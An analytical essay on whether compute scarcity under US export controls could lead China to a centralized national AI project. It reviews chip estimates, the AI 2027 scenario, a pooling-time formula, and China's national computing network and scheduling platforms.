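# Does Compute Scarcity Push China Toward a Centralized National AI Project?

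## What would a centralized national AI project be?

In a centralized national AI project, a single developer working under government direction can use most of its country's advanced computing power. China's AI industry appears to be split among competing companies, including the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But the United States restricts the chips these companies can obtain, and some analysts expect Beijing to respond by concentrating the country's chips in a single project. Judging whether this is happening requires being clear about what counts, because people use "centralization" for anything from a website that rents out idle servers to a state-run laboratory.

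### Compute, chips and clusters

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and Huawei makes the most powerful Chinese ones, the Ascend series. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory in them. US rules restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

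Chip speed is measured in arithmetic operations per second, and one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. Totals in EFLOPS are easy to misread because a chip does roughly twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts China's total at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 at 16-bit precision; at 8-bit precision, the same machines would total nearly 1,600. Analysts therefore often count in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. This method ignores memory and the links between chips, so it overrates chips whose peak speed is hard to reach in practice.

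Those links matter because training, the process that builds a model, needs a cluster of chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one job. Each chip handles part of the calculation and must keep exchanging results with the others, so slow links leave them all idle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

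Running a model for users (inference) takes the same kind of chips as training it. Inference is easier to spread across machines than training, since each request is a small separate job that can go to whichever machines are free. But a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between the two. Demand for inference is growing, and a China Telecom researcher cited by Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, expects it to take 80 percent of China's computing market by 2029. The compute available for building frontier models, meaning those at or near the best capability anywhere at the time, may therefore be much smaller than the national total.

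### The chip controls and the balance of compute

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it widened the rules to cover chips Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first thresholds. Policy has been less steady since then, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* recounts. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule. Late that year it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, under case-by-case licenses. The Commerce Department approved the export of about 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese firms between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, though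 how many arrived is unclear. In November 2026 the department issued a rule on rented compute, which Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarizes. The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for any foreign data center that provides large volumes of compute to Chinese companies, and gives centers that already do so 90 days to obtain one.

On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. A rough calculation gives a similar share for China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, which would make that total about 2 million. World sales by then were roughly 20 million, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute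 (yet)* (2026), so China's share would be about 10 percent. This calculation offers only modest support for the estimate, since both numbers come from Epoch and its range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The 10 percent figure also counts chips by the country where they end up, which is not always the country that uses them. Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power abroad, especially in Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put such remote access at 24 percent of China's AI computing power. The November rule threatens this access.

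In the Global Times report, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives China 21 percent and the United States 46 percent of computing capacity in general, a wider category than AI chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the leading American laboratories at roughly 30 times a Chinese national target. That ratio is best not relied on, because the paper counts each H100 as 4 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an EFLOPS), about double the 8-bit speed behind Epoch's Horinger figure, and compares the result with a Chinese number whose precision it does not state.

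### Four levels of centralization

The table lists four things people mean by China centralizing its compute, each with an observation that would show it.

| Level | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scheduling | A common platform lists and dispatches capacity that keeps its separate owners | Companies regularly run jobs through the platform on machines that belong to unrelated owners |
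| Chip rationing | The state decides who receives scarce chips | Officials block or cap purchases that buyer and seller had agreed on, or set quotas firm by firm |
| Concentration | One developer gets most of the country's advanced compute | One developer uses more than half of the advanced chips, and its domestic rivals stop attempting frontier-scale training |
| Takeover | The state merges or runs the leading developers | State appointees decide what the firms train and release, or staff and chips move into one body |

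Shared scheduling is best judged by how much work passes through a platform, because an operator can register a vast amount of capacity on one that hardly anyone uses. China's planned national computing network, which would link data centers across the country, aims at shared scheduling. The Global Times article quotes a Beijing professor who expects users to draw on computing power as readily as they turn on tap water. CSIS calls the same network China's "most ambitious effort at centralizing compute resources" and also predicts that China will build clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one laboratory can nearly match the Americans. The prediction may be right, but it concerns concentration, and a scheduling platform is weak evidence for that.

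A chip shortage amounts to rationing only if the government decides how many chips each company gets. If Huawei has a waiting list and sells to whoever pays most, the market is allocating the chips. A rule about the type of chip isn't rationing either. Tao describes guidelines that require data centers with government support to use only domestic chips, but these don't set how many each company gets. Good evidence of rationing would be Chinese records similar to the American licensing records, in which officials in Washington approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Beijing does control imports of at least one product. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that H200 chips began to enter China in August 2026 on terms that let the Chinese authorities judge each import separately.

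Concentration depends on who uses the compute, and ownership can be a misleading guide to that. Five American companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent theirs. Epoch AI estimates, with more caution than usual, that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply at that time. Even if all of those chips were in the United States, they would make up only about a seventh to a fifth of the American total, so American compute was far from concentrated as the table defines it.

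Compute could become concentrated without any government intending it. In a simple case from the same analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of world compute, and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's. Within five years they hold about 80 percent. That would not be a national project, which is why the definition at the start includes state direction. Similarly, a finding that one Chinese firm had pulled far ahead would not show who had decided it.

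Takeover is the level with the clearest records, since mergers and changes of management are usually documented, but who makes the decisions matters more than the legal form. A small shareholding by a state fund does not count as a takeover if the company's managers still choose what to train and when to release it.

A country can reach any of these levels without going on to the next. A marketplace for computing time can run for decades while its users remain rivals. Rationing can even work against concentration. If a ministry gave ten firms equal quotas, it would keep some in business that could not have got enough computing time on the market. Takeover can also happen without concentration, as it would if a government owned three laboratories outright but left them to compete for chips.

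### Three invented cases

Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents, split evenly among ten developers, and each developer can attempt a frontier model. What would leave only one able to do so?

A national marketplace for spare server time would not be a centralized national AI project. Data-center owners would list the hours they cannot fill, and any developer could buy them. Developers would keep their own chips, and the poorest would probably gain most, because they could rent computing power they could not afford to own. If anything, the country would end up with more competing developers. A rich firm might buy up all the spare hours, but its wealth, rather than the marketplace, would then be the cause of the concentration, and odd hours on scattered machines may be a poor substitute for a large cluster.

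An order that gives one firm first claim on new chips is rationing from the first day. Whether it becomes concentration depends on how much the firm takes and how fast supply grows. If the country adds a million H100-equivalents a year and the favored firm takes them all, the firm has 1.2 million out of 3 million (40 percent) after one year and 2.2 million out of 4 million (55 percent) after two. If the national stock instead triples in a year, the firm passes 50 percent in a little over six months. First claim on only a tenth of the new chips would change the race little.

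The nine other firms keep their 200,000 chips each. They can still serve customers and train smaller models, but they cannot match the favored firm's next large training run, and their hardware ages. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip appeared a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. This order can therefore leave only one firm competing at the frontier without any company changing hands or any engineer changing employers.

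The secret site, where the government sends researchers from several firms, adds an eleventh developer if nothing else changes. The firms lose good people, which may hurt them badly, but they keep their chips and can train their next models with their remaining staff. The site becomes the single developer in the race only if most of the chips go there too. Many observers would still take news of the site as proof of a national project, since it comes closest to the popular picture of one.

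A centralized national project would be hard to identify from outside. CSIS suggests that China might hide large clusters in aluminum smelters or in industrial parks near dams, where their power use would not stand out, but it gives no example of this. Epoch's work on Horinger shows that analysts can track a big site's growth by its cooling towers, but they can't tell from the towers whose model the site's chips are training.

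Of the three, only the order about chips by itself leaves a single developer in the race, because it deprives rivals of the one input they cannot get elsewhere. This also matters for judging the American controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes the purpose of one of them, the November rule, as limiting China's ability to train its best models on US chips. If controls cut a country's compute by a third, and its government responds by raising one developer's share from 20 to 60 percent, that developer has twice as much compute as before. The controls would then have weakened the industry as a whole but strengthened its leading developer, contrary to their purpose.

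## Why might chip scarcity lead to one?

A country short of chips may still have enough for one frontier developer if it stops supplying the others. The argument that China will do this rests on four premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. Training a frontier model takes a minimum amount of compute, which keeps rising. CSIS puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 25,000 chips, and the largest American training runs of late 2024 at about 100,000. Better methods reduce the need, however. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a weakened H100 for the Chinese market. The consultancy SemiAnalysis credited DeepSeek with at least 10,000 H800s, enough to do that in twelve days. But this leaves out the experiments before the final run, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the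 Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* ranks DeepSeek's models of that period with American ones from mid-2024. American laboratories also adopt efficient methods and spend the savings on bigger models, so last year's capability gets cheap while the frontier stays expensive. A more radical objection is that ever larger models may be the wrong route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, from a research center at Georgetown University, describes a project in Wuhan that supplements large models with agents that interact with natural environments.

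2. China has enough compute for one such developer but too little for several. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay by a group of forecasters, China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, while Google alone had about 15 percent. But the premise holds only for a certain range of requirements. If a frontier model needs few chips, several Chinese firms can train one and pooling is pointless. If it needs more than the whole country has, pooling fails.

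3. Beijing can see this and can move the chips. In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the semiconductor group that approves mergers and directs research money to private firms, as CSIS notes. The same reorganization gives some reason for doubt. The Ministry of Science and Technology had absorbed the duties of 15 other bodies in 2018, sank under the administrative load, and lost many of them again five years later. Power over mergers and grants is also some way short of power over chips that a company already runs. Officials may not know where all the smuggled chips are, and those would be about a third of the national total on Epoch AI's median estimate. Compute that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia is outside Beijing's jurisdiction altogether.

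4. Beijing wants parity enough to pay for it. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that it pursues AGI as a "sovereign capability", and quotes Xi Jinping urging the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI. Yet on Johnson's own account the leadership also wants AI deployed across the economy, for commercial value and political legitimacy. A single project would take chips from exactly that work. A government with both aims might leave the chips where they are and accept being some months behind.

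The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have a 24 percent chance. But a government that badly wanted parity would try harder to find and move the chips, so the premises aren't independent, and the combined chance should be somewhat higher.

### Concentrated compute and national totals

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper by Barath Harithas, states the argument most clearly. It appeared no later than February 18, 2025, when Harithas (2025), a paper on AI diffusion, cited it. He probably wrote *Securing the AGI Laurel* in late 2024 or early 2025, because it treats American holdings at the end of 2024 as a projection.

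Harithas argues that the gap in national chip totals matters less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China about 4.6 million. He compares the race to nuclear deterrence, where a country can be safe with far fewer weapons than its rival. He judged that China could already match training runs of 100,000 chips and could possibly follow American laboratories to 300,000 or 500,000.

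Harithas's count of 4.6 million accelerators excludes smuggled chips and treats the rest as equal, though 1.9 million are Huawei Ascends and another 1.9 million are H20s and B20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the export controls. China had only about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's figures. Either the average accelerator in Harithas's count is equivalent to about 0.3 of an H100, or fewer arrived than he projected. His comparison in EFLOPS is even less useful because the figures are for different numerical precisions.

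By his own numbers, the case for pooling was weak at the time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use about 2 percent of the 4.6 million, so even after a heavy discount for quality, several Chinese developers could each have had one. Pooling becomes necessary at the larger cluster sizes he expected next. But he also expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and wrote that by then "this hack will hit a wall". So even if pooling works as he describes, it only delays the point at which China has too few chips for a frontier model.

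Harithas suggests that the national computing network's target of 300 EFLOPS may be a feint, modest enough to avoid a strong American reaction. That is possible, but it makes this part of the paper hard to test, because a small public program would fit his prediction as well as a large one.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional timeline that follows the same reasoning. Its summary attributes China's decision to centralize largely to "their lack of compute".

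In the full text, the first half of which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, China's General Secretary begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. By then China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, or 3 million H100-equivalents, twice what it had a year earlier. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American models. The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him that China cannot ignore the AI race.

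In the scenario, this takes about a year. At first, the companies share only ideas because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of 2026, they are also sharing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and dividing tasks among one another's data centers. Eventually the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, and many are set to move to a Centralized Development Zone, a huge, guarded data center with offices and housing at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

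The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute from the start, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. In February 2027 the zone has 40 percent of the national total, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Later that year it has 60 percent, and DeepCent uses another 15 percent elsewhere. The government is both concentrating compute and taking it over. Even a government this determined does not get every chip, because recommendation algorithms and other services need some, many of the rest sit in small scattered clusters, and some companies do not want to give up large orders they have already secured.

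DeepCent still trails when the zone reaches 2 million H100-equivalents, because the leading American company has twice its compute. The AI Futures Project explains that China has 15% of the world's compute, so a Chinese project that pools 10 of those 15 percentage points faces an American leader with 15 to 20. It also lists fast and nearly complete Chinese centralization among its "conservative assumptions", which favor China in a calculation that America still wins. The speed of centralization in the scenario is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Futures Project had a reason to err on the fast side.

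Some of the scenario's inputs have held up. A later paper also titled *Compute Forecast*, from a scenario project about Europe, gives 11 percent as a plausible Chinese share for 2026 and cites an Epoch AI figure of 11.5 percent. Traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money market, were more skeptical of nationalization, at one point giving it a 9 percent chance.

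### How much time would pooling buy?

Pooling chips helps only while a frontier model needs more compute than the largest Chinese developer has but less than the state could gather. Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents, the largest developer has 20 percent of them, and the state could raise that share to 60 percent. Pooling would then let China keep training frontier models for as long as the compute they need takes to grow from 400,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

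Call the developer's share before pooling *s*, the share that the state can pool *u*, and the yearly growth factor of the requirement *g*. Pooling multiplies the developer's compute by *u*/*s*. After *T* years the requirement has grown by *g* to the power *T*, so the gain is used up when that equals *u*/*s*:

*T* = ln(*u*/*s*) / ln(*g*)

With *s* = 0.2, *u* = 0.6 and *g* = 5, pooling triples the developer's compute and buys 0.68 years, or about 8 months.

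The inputs are illustrative. For *u*, the scenario's figures of almost 50 percent at first and 75 percent later give a rough range. For *s*, the scenario's compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), estimates that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu together had 9 percent of world AI compute at the end of 2024, when China as a whole used about 14 percent. The four companies therefore averaged 16 percent of Chinese compute each, so 20 percent is a reasonable guess for the largest.

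The value of *g* is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.8-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4.1 to 5.6, so 5 is a fair value for the total arithmetic in a training run. But part of that growth came from longer runs. The speed of the hardware used for them grew only 3.2-fold a year, and Dean projects 3.4-fold annual growth for all the compute of the leading American company. Pooling adds hardware but doesn't lengthen runs, so the lower rate is arguably better. The table shows both rates, with *u* at 60 percent.

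| Largest developer's share before pooling | Its compute is multiplied by | Time bought if *g* = 5 | Time bought if *g* = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 19 months | 26 months |
| 10% | 6 | 13 months | 18 months |
| 20% | 3 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 30% | 2 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 40% | 1.5 | 3 months | 4 months |

The result depends heavily on *s*. Pooling helps most when a country's chips are spread evenly, and little when the market has already concentrated them. It is therefore easy to exaggerate the gain by measuring it from a company that doesn't have the most compute. DeepSeek, with 1 of China's 15 points, would get ten times its compute from a pool of 10 points, a gain of 17 months at *g* = 5. But if another Chinese firm already has three times as much compute as DeepSeek, the country's best developer would gain far less.

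The formula also assumes that the national stock of chips stays fixed. If the stock doubles every year, as China's does in *AI 2027* up to mid-2026, a requirement that grows fivefold each year outpaces it by only 2.5-fold, and the same pooling gains 14 months. But the calculation may overstate the benefit, because it assumes that engineers can make the pooled chips work together without loss and that the state can move them at once. A transfer that took a year, as in the scenario, could use up much of the benefit before it finished.

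The formula also leaves out a drawback of pooling compute. The Wire China points out that AI development involves experimentation and rapid iteration as well as the single big training run. Pooling gives the favored developer more compute for experiments, but it prevents many experiments by rivals, whose results the developer could have learned from.

It is unclear how many chips a frontier training run now requires. The largest American data center holds roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging from Epoch AI's comparison of it with Huawei's Horinger site. A run that used the whole data center would already require as much computing power as the top of the estimated range for China's stock at the end of 2025. Runs may well use less than a whole site, in which case pooling China's chips would still be of some use.

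The gain comes only once. A developer that has raised its share of compute from 20 to 60 percent could at most raise it to 100, which would gain it less than four months at *g* = 5 and leave nothing for the rest of the economy. Any further growth has to come from new chips, and the outlook for those is poor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

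The United States could also respond with a national project of its own. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that an American project spending the same share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak, about $244 billion a year for three years, could carry out a training run about two years ahead of schedule. This gain is not strictly comparable to China's, because it would come from new spending, while China's would come from moving existing chips. Still, a Chinese project that provoked an American one would probably leave China further behind.

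### The rival prediction

The same shortage could instead favor having many developers. Firms that can't buy enough chips look for ways to need fewer, and most of these ways are available to many firms.

Chinese developers can also compensate for scarce chips by using them more efficiently. Many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with slow links between them, the kind American export rules had left it with. CSIS reports that researchers at American universities have reproduced some of DeepSeek's results from its published papers, and Chinese competitors can presumably do the same. The CSIS paper also cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms improve performance threefold a year for a given amount of compute. One year of that progress is worth as much as raising a developer's share of the available compute from 20 to 60 percent, and the improvement continues the next year. American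 developers benefit from better algorithms too, though, so efficiency does more to keep Chinese firms competitive than to close the gap.

A firm can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation and takes far less compute than developing the same capabilities from scratch. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and favors strict export controls, says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation of American models. If it is right, a Chinese developer can stay near the frontier with modest resources as long as others keep advancing it. Distillation can't easily take a developer past the models it copies, so it is less useful to a national project that aims to lead.

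When one company publishes its model's weights, others can adapt the model without paying to train it again, so companies can share the results of a large training run while keeping their own chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes China as using open models, among other means, to work around its compute constraints.

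Chinese firms can each get around the domestic chip shortage on their own by renting compute abroad. Dean assumed that Chinese users had about half of the AI compute located outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. That would be about a third of all the compute they used at the end of 2024. If the American rule of November 2026 ends these rentals, firms will have to rely on chips inside China, which are the ones Beijing can reassign. Tighter controls could therefore make pooling more likely.

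Harithas's CSIS paper predicts that China will look for compute-efficient algorithms as well as pool its chips, and a single project could do both. The case for pooling depends on how much it matters to be at the frontier rather than a few months behind. If a short lag is tolerable, many developers can get by with efficient methods, copying and rented machines, and nationalizing them would do Beijing more harm than good. If leading models greatly speed up the research that produces their successors, as they do in *AI 2027*, a lag of months could grow quickly, and gaining even 8 months might seem to justify nationalization.

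If the pooling argument is right, we should see fewer Chinese firms attempt frontier-scale training as it requires more chips, and see officials order those that stop to give their chips to the one that continues. The rival prediction is that many Chinese firms will stay close to one another, some distance behind American firms. The orders would be stronger evidence for pooling than the falling number of firms, since firms can also drop out for lack of money. The AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did.

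## What do China's state computing networks do?

CSIS called the national computing network China's most ambitious effort to centralize computing power. The network grew out of a policy on where to build data centers. It now consists of those data centers, fast cables between them and several online platforms where users can rent computing time. The machines still have many separate owners, and the platforms provide access to only a small part of the country's capacity.

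### From data-center sites to a national network

The policy originated in Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower. The Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* traces it to 2011, when Li Zhanshu, a provincial leader who later became Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed a development zone there. The zone attracted data centers, and other inland regions followed. In May 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, and three other agencies issued a national plan with eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters. Four of the hubs, in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, would handle work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup storage. The other four cover big cities and their surroundings.

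The government launched the program in February 2022 under the name East Data, West Computing, eight months before the first American chip controls. By August 2024 it had put in 44 billion yuan (about $6 billion), and total investment had passed 200 billion yuan.

The industry ministry and five other bodies introduced shared scheduling in an action plan issued in October 2023. In CSET's English translation, *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), the agencies propose platforms that can send jobs across regions and different types of chip, and a common system for identifying machines. They "encourage all parties to explore" scheduling, but the passage does not require owners to take part.

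The same plan contains the target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025 that Harithas thought might be a feint. That target covered all of the country's computing capacity, including ordinary servers, and AI compute was to make up 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS. At the end of 2025 the government reported 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute, 15 times as much. The ministries do not state the precision they used for the target, and if it was 32-bit, the true ratio is closer to 8. A government that wanted to look modest would hardly have published the 2025 figure, so it is more likely that planners in 2023 did not foresee how fast companies would buy AI chips.

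In 2026 the network became a national priority. The Five-Year Plan for 2026–30 includes it, and in April the leadership made it one of "six networks", according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The other five are water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. This puts compute among the public utilities, but the NDRC does not plan to build the whole network itself. In June its spokesperson Li Chao said market forces would play the decisive role and the commission would coordinate and give guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

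On October 9 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth based on advanced technology. National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) summarizes the guidelines, which mention the computing network in one clause of the ninth item, next to a national blockchain network. Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026) reproduces the official text, which includes a passage on industrial clusters that sounds more like centralization. In it, the leadership calls for gathering resources and concentrating firms, but also, in the same sentence, for a division of labor. The passage covers every emerging industry from new materials to aerospace.

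A week later Xi visited Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people in Inner Mongolia. Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* reports that he called East Data, West Computing and the national network an important decision of the Central Committee and asked officials to make sure finished data centers run efficiently. *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (曾, 2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, quotes him warning that he worried most about disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and then scatters, and about blind competition that ignores local conditions.

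Xi was speaking of new industries in general, and he told local governments to build what suits their own resources. His warning could lead Beijing to approve fewer data centers, but it gives no reason to expect that Alibaba or Tencent will have to give up chips. Ulanqab itself looks like the opposite of a single project. By June it had attracted 89 data-center projects with a total investment of over 500 billion yuan, and the investors included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

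Later in October, a five-year plan for information technology from the Party's cyberspace commission repeated the instruction to speed up the network. Dong Yu, a planning scholar at Tsinghua University, describes the plan as a shift from scattered technical efforts to a strategic integration of compute, systems, models and applications, according to Yesky's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发，部署 6G 商用与全国一体化算力网*. If he is right, officials now think of all four as one system, though many firms can still compete in each.

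The most specific commitment to scheduling came in November, in a roadmap for the telecommunications network, another of the six networks. Three agencies signed it on November 17 with the State Council's consent, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《新一代通信网建设实施方案》印发* (2026). Global Times reports that the agencies plan to establish a unified national platform to monitor and schedule compute, and to support clusters of more than 10,000 cards (circuit boards that each carry an AI chip). At least four platforms exist now, with different names and ways of counting.

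### How a user hires compute

Suppose a robotics start-up in Wuhan wants to adapt a model to its own data, which will take 64 AI chips for three days. Officials have described the parts of the process in more detail than how they fit together, so some of the sequence below is inference.

Owners must first register their machines with a platform, which gives each resource an identifier, much as a web address identifies a site. The national computing internet service platform had issued 11.98 million identifiers by the end of September 2026, according to UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that another platform, the China computing power platform, offers over 2,000 computing products and more than 300 large models. A product is presumably something like an hour on eight chips of a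 given type.

The start-up then looks for an offer with the right price and type of chip. The chip matters because software written for Nvidia's chips needs reworking before it runs well on Huawei's. Regional nodes are supposed to help by connecting local customers with suppliers elsewhere, and the government had approved 17 of them by September 2026. People still do some of the matching by hand. At the conference where Hubei province opened its node, organizers published one list of what users needed and another of what suppliers could provide.

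The start-up then has to send its job to the machines. If it has 100 terabytes of data, the transfer would take about 33 minutes over a 400-gigabit link that no one else was using. The same transfer would take nine days over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection, so the fast links help only users who can connect to them. More than 70 transmission channels now link the hubs with the main areas of demand.

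Lost data can slow a transfer even on a fast link. Liu Yunjie, a leading network scientist, writes in the Party journal *Qiushi* that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5 percent of data packets halves transmission efficiency and losing more than 1 percent cuts it almost to zero. Ginger River Review, a newsletter on Chinese policy, translated his article.

Distance is a small problem for this customer. In the 2023 plan, the agencies wanted delays between hubs of at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometers of fiber, so the limit would be 15 milliseconds. That delay makes no difference to a three-day job, although it would be too long for high-frequency trading.

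Once the data arrive, the data center's own software presumably starts the job, and all 64 chips are at one site. Liu wants to go much further and join the country's computing centers into "one immense supercomputer". That would require distant sites to work on the same job, which is far harder than choosing one site for each job.

Finally, the start-up pays, probably by the chip-hour if it is buying machine time. This job uses 4,608 chip-hours. Sellers of access to a finished model can instead charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, though the People's Daily Online article describes token-based billing as a business that has yet to grow. Local governments may cover part of the bill with computing vouchers. In Hubei, voucher claims come mainly from chip design, health care, research and animation.

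Most of these customers are probably small. Officials are also testing "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small and medium-sized companies, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

The machines in these networks belong to whoever paid for them. Around Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, the Jamestown Foundation found sites belonging to the state operators China Mobile and China Telecom, along with planned sites for three state banks, Huawei and the private cloud company UCloud.

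It is less clear who may refuse a job. An owner who does not want outside work can presumably keep machines off the list. But in September 2026 the industry ministry still had to write the rules on interconnection, service quality and responsibility for safe operation, according to Zhejiang Online's *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). Those rules may matter more for centralization than the size of any platform. If they let officials move a favored job to the front of the queue on a private company's machines, shared scheduling would become a kind of rationing. The government could probably do this already on China Mobile's and China Telecom's machines, because it controls both companies.

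### How much compute do the platforms reach?

According to Global Times (2026), which cites the National Data Administration, China had 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025. The official total rose to 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June 2026 and to 2,592 by the end of September. The reports don't state the numerical precision, but it appears to be 16-bit. The June total was 177 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, close to Tao's figure of 788 at 16-bit precision for that month.

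An H100 does about one petaflop at 16 bits, so the total for the end of 2025 equals roughly 1.6 million H100s. The estimate based on Epoch AI's figures was higher, at about 2 million. Undeclared smuggled chips could explain the difference, but the amount of smuggling is so uncertain that there may be no real gap.

The table compares three of the platforms with the official total nearest in date.

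| Platform | Reported capacity | Date | Share of national AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| National trial and verification platform | 110 EFLOPS available for scheduling; 1,129 facilities monitored | End of 2025 | 7% |
| National supercomputing internet | 250,000 GPU cards and 3.5 million ordinary processor cores | July 2026 | At most 11% |
| National computing internet service platform | 362 EFLOPS pooled | End of September 2026 | 14% |

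The 7 percent is the least certain of these shares. The data administration describes the 110 EFLOPS only as "computing power", which may include ordinary servers, and doesn't state the numerical precision. The share would be closer to 14 percent if the figure were for 32-bit calculations, and under 4 percent if half of the capacity were ordinary servers. The figure for the supercomputing internet assumes that every card matches an H100, which few Chinese cards do. The shares can't be added together because the same machine may appear on several platforms.

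The supercomputing internet has the largest single pool. Its core node in Zhengzhou, in central China, went into full operation in July 2026 after a trial that began in February. Wu (2026) reports for the state news site ECNS that the node has about 100,000 AI cards and is open to developers of large models. That is as many chips as CSIS counted in the largest American training runs of late 2024. But a pool like this can serve thousands of small customers at once, so its size alone does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model there.

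All of these figures count machines, not how much work the platforms handle. He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, said in September that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies can find, schedule and use them. His remark suggests that companies were not yet doing so routinely.

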